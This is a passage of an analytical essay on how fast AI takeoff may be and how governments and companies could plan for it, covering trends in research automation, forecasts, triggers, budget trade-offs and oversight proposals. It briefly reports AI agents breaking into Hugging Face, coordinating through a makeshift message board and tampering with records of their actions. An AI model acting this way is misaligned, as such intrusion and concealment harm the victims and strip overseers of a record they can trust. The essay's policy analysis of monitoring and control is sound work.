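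Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project used it to revise its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. That roughly matches METR's numbers, since 80% of a 90% increase is 72%. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was under 4% even in their most aggressive forecast.

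They now all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They mean an AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They reached this forecast by extending several trends.

| What they extended | When the superhuman researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
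| The speed-up of software research per point on the index | July or December 2027 |
| The levels of automation that Anthropic reported | Late 2027 |
| Researchers' own estimates of their productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
| The group's earlier model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The last date moves later if the model also has to match a smaller speed-up in May.

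The dates agree quite well, but the methods aren't independent. Nearly all of them rely on about a year of data from Anthropic, so an unusual year there would affect most of them in the same way. Lifland and colleagues also warn that they wrote quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions.

The projected date also depends on the choice of curve. Anthropic's automation figure rose from about 1% to 26% in six months. Claude would lead all of the company's research by mid-November 2026 if the figure kept growing by the same percentage each month, or by about February 2028 if it kept rising by the same number of points. Lifland and colleagues' date of late 2027 falls between the two, which is reasonable, but six months of data isn't enough to tell which curve is right.

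### Which findings bear on takeoff speed

The companies' automation figures are evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. If AI leads a quarter of the research today rather than a hundredth, less remains to automate. But these figures alone are not a reason to expect a shorter gap between human-level and superhuman AI, even if human-level AI arrives in 2028 instead of 2040.

Most of the AI Futures Project's forecast is also about when human-level AI will arrive. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is close to human-level AI as surveys define it, so most of the forecast ends about where the two-year period for fast takeoff begins. One of their methods does reach superintelligence in about a year, but only if software improvements alone can sustain an explosion. Cotra's headline about superintelligence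 within a year likewise begins with "if acceleration compounds". Neither is independent evidence for a fast takeoff, because each depends on a condition that includes much of what sceptics dispute.

METR's estimate bears on takeoff speed because it concerns the strength of the loop. Davidson divides the loop into three stages: better AI provides more research labour, which increases total research effort, which produces better AI. In the simple model, *r* is the product of the three effects. Suppose 10% better AI provides 10% more labour, 10% more labour adds only 5% to total effort because experiments don't increase, and 10% more effort eventually improves AI by 20%. Then *r* is 1 × 0.5 × 2 = 1, and a small change at any stage determines whether progress speeds up.

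Davidson raised his estimate for the first stage most, because a fairly modest rise in ability seems to have provided a lot of extra labour. He raised the third a little, since part of the recent acceleration seems to have come from progress getting easier. He changed his estimate only slightly for the second stage, where computing power could become a bottleneck. The pace of progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the view that extra labour barely helps. It doesn't test the more plausible view that the bottleneck appears later, at several times today's pace.

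Davidson also became more cautious as he revised his essay. In a version from 12 November, he wrote that the doubling "rules out" strong bottleneck views. Six days later, he said only that it counts against the most extreme of them. METR had seen no evidence of serious bottlenecks over the next year, but Davidson noted that the evaluators weren't confident and that Anthropic had removed their analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

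The doubling is weaker evidence of an explosion than it looks, because progress would speed up during automation even if *r* were below 1. A factory that is replacing its workers with faster machines produces more each month, but once the workers are all gone, output rises only if the machines keep improving. AI research may now be in the replacement stage, when progress would accelerate whether the feedback loop was strong or weak. The clearest test would be whether doubling times keep shrinking after AI has taken over nearly all of the work, with the supply of chips held constant. By then a takeoff might already have begun, so earlier estimates of the separate stages would be more useful. Some of the data for those estimates may be among the figures that Anthropic removed.

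Naam wrote in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's report weakens that part of his case, but a doubling falls far short of runaway acceleration, and he could still be right about how strong the loop is. Davidson read the same report as the AI Futures Project and said he was less convinced than they seemed to be that an explosion is coming. People who have studied the newest evidence closely still disagree about what happens after AI automates AI research.

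## How the answer changes safety planning

Governments and AI companies have to prepare for human-level AI before anyone knows how fast takeoff will be. Some preparations make sense at any speed. Others are worthwhile only if takeoff is fast, and a few that would help in a slow takeoff could do harm in a fast one. The likelihood of a fast takeoff therefore affects what governments and companies should do first.

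### What takeoff speed changes

Suppose a regulator reviews a company's AI systems every six months. If progress were ten times faster than today, each review would have to cover as much progress as now takes five years. To see no more change between reviews than it does now, the regulator would have to return every 18 days. Progress would also continue during long investigations. METR's evaluators had eleven weeks of access to Anthropic in 2026. At ten times today's pace, the company would make as much progress in that time as it now makes in about two years.

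Reviewers would also have far more work to check. In GovAI's September paper on an intelligence explosion, 22 researchers estimate how much research AI could do at one company once it matches human experts. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 on a research task that takes a person a day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Even at the low end, a company with 4,000 human researchers would have 500 automated ones for each human. Each human would then have less than a minute of the working day to check each automated researcher's work.

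People would have to use AI to check AI. Jeong reported that Dawn Song, one of the 22, says this is already necessary, but nobody yet knows how to do it reliably. Companies could test AI monitors for years during a slow takeoff, on systems that people still understood, but in a fast one they might have to trust monitors they'd had no time to test.

A longer takeoff also allows more time for a warning accident, one serious enough to change people's minds but not too serious to recover from. If such accidents happened at random about once every five years, the chance of at least one would be 33% during a two-year takeoff and 98% during a twenty-year one. The real difference is probably smaller, because accidents depend on how much AI people build and use, and in a fast takeoff they would build and use a lot of it in two years.

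Warnings can come before takeoff, too. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Two months later, the heads of the leading companies were calling for slower development. That is quick by political standards, but if AI were advancing ten times faster, those two months would have brought as much progress as 20 months do at today's pace.

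Faster progress also widens leads. If a developer is four months ahead of its nearest rival and both start moving ten times as fast, the same four months will amount to more than three years of progress at today's pace. According to the GovAI paper, a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and rivals who expected this might threaten or attack it first. The lead would shrink if rivals could copy the leader's methods.

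Some defences would fall behind no matter how good AI became. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture every dose of vaccine and give it to a patient. Defenders have a better chance of keeping up in cybersecurity, where attack and defence are both mostly software.

The sharpest disagreement is about alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In a slow takeoff, developers could build a slightly superhuman system, find where their alignment methods fail and improve them. If diagnosing and fixing a failure takes six months, a two-year takeoff allows four attempts and a twenty-year takeoff allows forty. In a fast takeoff, the methods would have to work before human-level AI arrived, unless AI could improve them as quickly as it improved itself.

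Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people will get only one attempt at aligning a system powerful enough to overpower humanity, because nobody will be left to try again if it fails. They want an international halt to developing more capable AI. A slow takeoff wouldn't remove the problem they describe, because some system would still be the first that people couldn't stop.

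Paul Christiano, replying to Yudkowsky in 2022, agreed that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but argued that people can learn something from experiments and failures before it. How much they can learn depends on how closely the earlier systems resemble the critical one. In a fast takeoff, the last system people had studied properly might be years of progress behind it.

### Three plans

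What researchers think of fast takeoff can point a planner towards one of three plans.

| Researchers' view of fast takeoff | Its place in the plan | What comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Most or nearly all hold it | Base case | Work that people must finish before human-level AI arrives |
| Many take it seriously, but most don't hold it | Contingency | Reserved staff and money, and agreed triggers |
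| Fringe | None of its own | Ordinary regulation, with corrections as problems appear |

A planner who treats fast takeoff as the base case has to ask whether people can finish each project in time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) agree that it makes sense to leave some work to superhuman AI, which would arrive soon and do it better. For instance, if AI is about to transform drug discovery, there is little point in paying more people to search for new drugs by hand.

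But some problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them, such as people using AI to seize power. Some solutions will take years even with AI's help, because countries negotiate treaties slowly and politicians serve fixed terms. Others are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superhuman AI. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources in a world with superhuman AI to a 20% chance of having everything. They could therefore agree now to share, but once one of them had won, it would have no reason to. AI researchers can influence companies by refusing to work for them, but only until AI can do their jobs. In the base-case plan, this work comes first.

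MacAskill and Moorhouse think an intelligence explosion by 2100 is more likely than not, and that it could easily start in the next ten years. But their case for preparing doesn't depend on a two-year takeoff. According to a summary of their paper, they expect roughly a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can do the work of human researchers, even without a feedback loop in software.

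If researchers take fast takeoff seriously but don't expect it, a planner can build her main plan around a slower transition and keep a second plan ready for a fast one. She needs people who work only on the second plan and can't be reassigned when other work gets busy. Everyone also needs to agree in advance on which signs will trigger it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest one such trigger, the point when AI has automated half of machine-learning researchers' work. They worry that without a trigger, each advance will look too small to act on. The observers CSET describes already disagree about whether a feedback loop has begun, and they are unlikely to agree more easily during a crisis.

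A trigger has to come early enough to leave time to prepare. If the automated share of research doubles every three months and a government needs six months to get ready, the government must start when the share is 12.5% to be ready at 50%. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research in August 2026, which is already above 12.5%. But leading a task under supervision isn't the same as automating it, so whether the trigger has been reached could depend on which measure is used.

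False alarms are also likely. Suppose fast takeoff has a 10% chance, and the trigger would go off in 90% of fast takeoffs and 30% of slow ones. Out of 100 futures, it would go off in nine of the ten fast ones and 27 of the 90 slow ones, so a takeoff that set it off would have only a 25% chance of being fast. The first trigger should therefore start easily reversible measures, such as more frequent inspections. If a second, independent trigger of the same quality also went off, the chance would rise to 50%, which could justify stronger measures.

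If fast takeoff were a fringe idea, regulators could mostly wait to see what harm AI does, hold companies liable for it and tighten the rules. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues in detail for something close to this plan. They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as other technologies have, and would put the main defences where the damage happens instead of inside the model. A model lacks the information to determine whether a persuasive email is for marketing or fraud, so they would rather improve spam filters, browsers and staff training.

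Even this plan partly allows for surprises. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help whatever happens, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory reporting of accidents. They also favour more competition and open models, which anyone can download, but they are cautious about both because either could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They want policymakers to be better prepared to change their approach if AI develops differently than expected.

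Narayanan has since made clearer what would justify changing course. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a large machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) called the "normal technology" framework correct unless there is a discontinuity. In September, he wrote that even if AI did every well-specified task, people would still do the essential, hard-to-specify work between tasks. This would limit the speed of progress and help people stay in control. Self-improvement with no people involved could remove that safeguard, and he thinks it is a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses.

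A prominent sceptic and two people who expect an intelligence explosion would all monitor the automation of AI research, but they differ on when to act. If takeoff is fast, a regulator who waits until people are no longer involved in the research may have almost no time to respond. If it is slow, a regulator who steps in at 50% automation could needlessly delay useful research for years.

### Dividing the effort

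Most organisations will want to prepare for both cases, so they have to divide their effort. Suppose a funder can pay for one more project. One candidate would be worth *F* in a fast takeoff and nothing in a slower one. The other would be worth *S* in a slower takeoff and nothing in a fast one. If the probability of a fast takeoff is *p*, their expected values are *p* × *F* and (1 − *p*) × *S*. The project for the fast case is the better choice when

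*F* / *S* > (1 − *p*) / *p*

The chance that human-level AI arrives at all doesn't affect this choice, because it reduces both expected values by the same proportion.

| Probability of fast takeoff | How many times as valuable the fast-case project must be | Best share of budget for the fast case, equal value | Best share if fast-case work is worth three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 1% | 3% |
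| 10% | 9 | 10% | 25% |
| 20% | 4 | 20% | 43% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 90% | 96% |

A funder with no view of her own could take *p* from surveys. The median answer in 2023 was 10%, so the next project for the fast case would have to be worth nine times as much as the competing project. But if she trusts every respondent equally, she should use the mean, which can be much higher. In the Müller–Bostrom survey, the median was also 10% but the mean was 19%. The required ratio is about four at 19%, and two at Christiano's estimate of one in three.

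Work on the fast case could well be several times as valuable as work on the slow case. Few people do it, so the easiest improvements may still be left to make. Today's work also matters more if takeoff is fast, because there may be no chance to redo it. In a slow takeoff, later researchers will have time to redo it with better knowledge of the systems, so much of it will make little difference.

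Preparing for a fast takeoff might be worth less than preparing for a slow one, because researchers have to guess what the systems will be like and may not get time to test their guesses. Some fast takeoffs might also go well or badly regardless of preparation. Suppose one project would raise the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point in a fast takeoff, and another would raise it by three points in a slow one. The first project is the better choice only if the probability of a fast takeoff is above 75%.

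The rule applies to the *next* unit of effort, so the best choice changes as a funder spends more. The first person to write an emergency plan will probably achieve more than the hundredth. The last two columns of the table assume that each doubling of the effort on a case adds the same amount of value. On that assumption, even a 10% chance of fast takeoff justifies a tenth of the budget, or a quarter if work on the fast case is three times as valuable. If returns diminish more slowly, the more likely case should get a larger share. For example, if value rises with the square root of effort and work on both cases is equally valuable, a 20% chance of fast takeoff justifies only about 6% of the budget.

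Some safety projects help whether takeoff is fast or slow, and these are often the best choice. For example, a project that provides three units of benefit in either case has a higher expected benefit than one that provides ten units only in a fast takeoff, if the probability of a fast takeoff is below 30%.

The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* points out that the probability of a fast takeoff depends partly on whether companies choose to automate AI research. A policy that cut that probability by a quarter, say from 20% to 15%, might be worth adopting even if it did nothing to prepare people for a fast takeoff that still happened.

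### Reporting, resident overseers and brakes

Most of the GovAI paper's recommendations form a contingency plan. Its 22 authors want governments to prepare measures now and activate them as evidence emerges, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking.

They begin with information. Companies use their newest systems internally first, so AI could take over much of their research without outsiders noticing. The authors suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report, to them and to outside auditors:

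- how much of the research AI does, and how fast AI is improving;
- how the company divides its research spending between people, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI researchers;
- how far slow training runs, or shortages of computing power and data, hold progress back;
- how the company oversees its internal AI systems, and what has gone wrong with them.

The figures on spending and shortages would help outsiders estimate how strong the feedback loop is, which is much of what researchers disagree about. Reporting would therefore help governments choose between the three plans, and it is worth having under any of them.

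The paper also suggests placing independent auditors or supervisors inside some companies. One of its models is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at nuclear power plants. An on-site overseer could notice a sudden change within days, without waiting for the next review.

Other proposals would let governments slow or stop research. One would limit how much AI's capabilities may increase within a given period. Suppose the limit for each calendar year were two years of progress at today's rate. A company moving at ten times that rate would reach the limit in about ten weeks and then have to wait until January. But enforcing the limit would require much better measurements. Reasonable analyses by METR put Anthropic's recent progress at anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, so a company accused of breaking the limit could easily dispute the result.

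A more direct way to slow AI research would be to arrange for data centres to pause particular computing jobs. Companies already use their own safety thresholds to decide when to strengthen their safeguards, but each company measures whether it has reached them. An arrangement with data centres would not depend on the company's judgement, though someone could abuse it. The paper warns that a government might slow down every company except its favourite.

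Companies are also unlikely to slow down alone. Martin sees a fatalistic belief in the industry that if someone can invent a technology, someone eventually will. That makes an indefinite pause look impractical, and leaves "pacing" as a way to slow development just enough for safeguards to catch up. Each company would need to know that its competitors were slowing down too. The GovAI authors and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* therefore want tools for verifying agreements to be ready before anyone needs them.

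MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest, counterintuitively, that starting an intelligence explosion sooner could slow it down. If developers found better algorithms now, there would be fewer left to find later, so the feedback loop would reach its limit earlier. This would give people more time during takeoff but less time before it. That is a bad tradeoff if, as Yudkowsky and Soares think, alignment has to work by the time a dangerous system arrives.

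### Precaution and present harms

Someone might object that preparing for a fast takeoff doesn't require a consensus that one will happen, since people insure their houses without expecting a fire. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue similarly that much of the preparation they recommend would have few downsides if no intelligence explosion came, and that anyone who waits for certainty will start too late.

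The objection is right about precautions that have little downside, but it doesn't settle what to do when a measure is safe at one takeoff speed but dangerous at another. Suppose that releasing a powerful open model would do ten units of good in a slow takeoff and forty units of harm in a fast one. Releasing it is then the right choice only if the probability of a fast takeoff is below 20%. Advice to take precautions doesn't help here, because a ban also has risks. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed to the same weaknesses.

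They would also reject the calculation. They think nobody has a sound basis for such probabilities, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to use. They prefer policies that will help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI turns out to be correct. That is sensible when such a policy exists, but by their own account, open models could help if one view is correct and be dangerous if the other is. A government that allows open models is acting as though the dangerous case is unlikely, even if it never estimates the probability.

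Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger point about legitimacy. They argue that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government can pay for an emergency plan based on a minority view without wronging anybody. But if it shuts down data centres or bans a kind of research, it owes the people affected a reason they could accept, and broad agreement among researchers would help provide one.

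Another objection is that planning for a disputed future takes effort away from harms that are already happening, such as surveillance and discrimination. Some also suspect that talk of an intelligence explosion serves AI companies' interests. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls the explosion one of the promises of the AI boom. He notes that Anthropic commissioned METR's study of Anthropic's progress, which came out about two weeks before the company was due to go public. That is a good reason to want figures that companies neither pay for nor edit, but it doesn't show that METR's figures are wrong.

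When a budget is fixed, work on fast takeoff competes with work on present harms. Work on present harms is useful however AI develops, whereas work on fast takeoff is useful only if human-level AI arrives and takeoff is then fast. If the chance of human-level AI is 50% and the chance that fast takeoff follows is 10%, the combined chance is 5%. Work on fast takeoff would then have to be worth 20 times as much, if fast takeoff happens, as equally expensive work on present harms. The stakes may be that high, but whoever proposes the work should have to show that they are.

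Much of the work serves both purposes, though. Accident reporting, independent audits and better defences against biological attacks would all be useful even if takeoff never came. Narayanan and Kapoor add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that resilience, the ability to cope with shocks, is important against diffuse harms as well as catastrophes. Planners who start with measures like these will divert few resources from present problems. They face harder choices only when they reach work that is useless unless takeoff is fast.

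### The cost of getting the consensus wrong

Suppose researchers give fast takeoff an average probability of 10%, but an adviser tells a minister that nearly all of them expect it, so she plans on 90%. She will then fund a project for fast takeoff even if it would be only an eighth as valuable in that case as a rival project would be in a gradual one. At 10%, it would have to be nine times as valuable. On the table's assumptions, she will spend 90% of her budget on the fast case instead of 10%. If AI then improves gradually, she will have neglected the problems it causes.

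A false claim of consensus is also easy to refute by looking up the 2023 median, and readers who see it refuted may stop believing the weaker claim that many researchers take fast takeoff seriously. The Future of Life Institute makes only this weaker kind of claim, about an intelligence explosion, but supports it with the doubtful figure of 53% of researchers.

The opposite mistake is to conclude from the lack of consensus that there is nothing to prepare for. If every researcher gave fast takeoff a 40% chance, none of them would think it more likely than not, but a minister would still have good reason to prepare for it.

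Dismissing the possibility of a fast takeoff can also be harder to correct than overestimating it. A government that prepares too much can usually cut the budget the following year, though governments are slower to give up emergency powers. If it waits for researchers to agree, a two-year takeoff might end before it can negotiate a treaty that takes three years.
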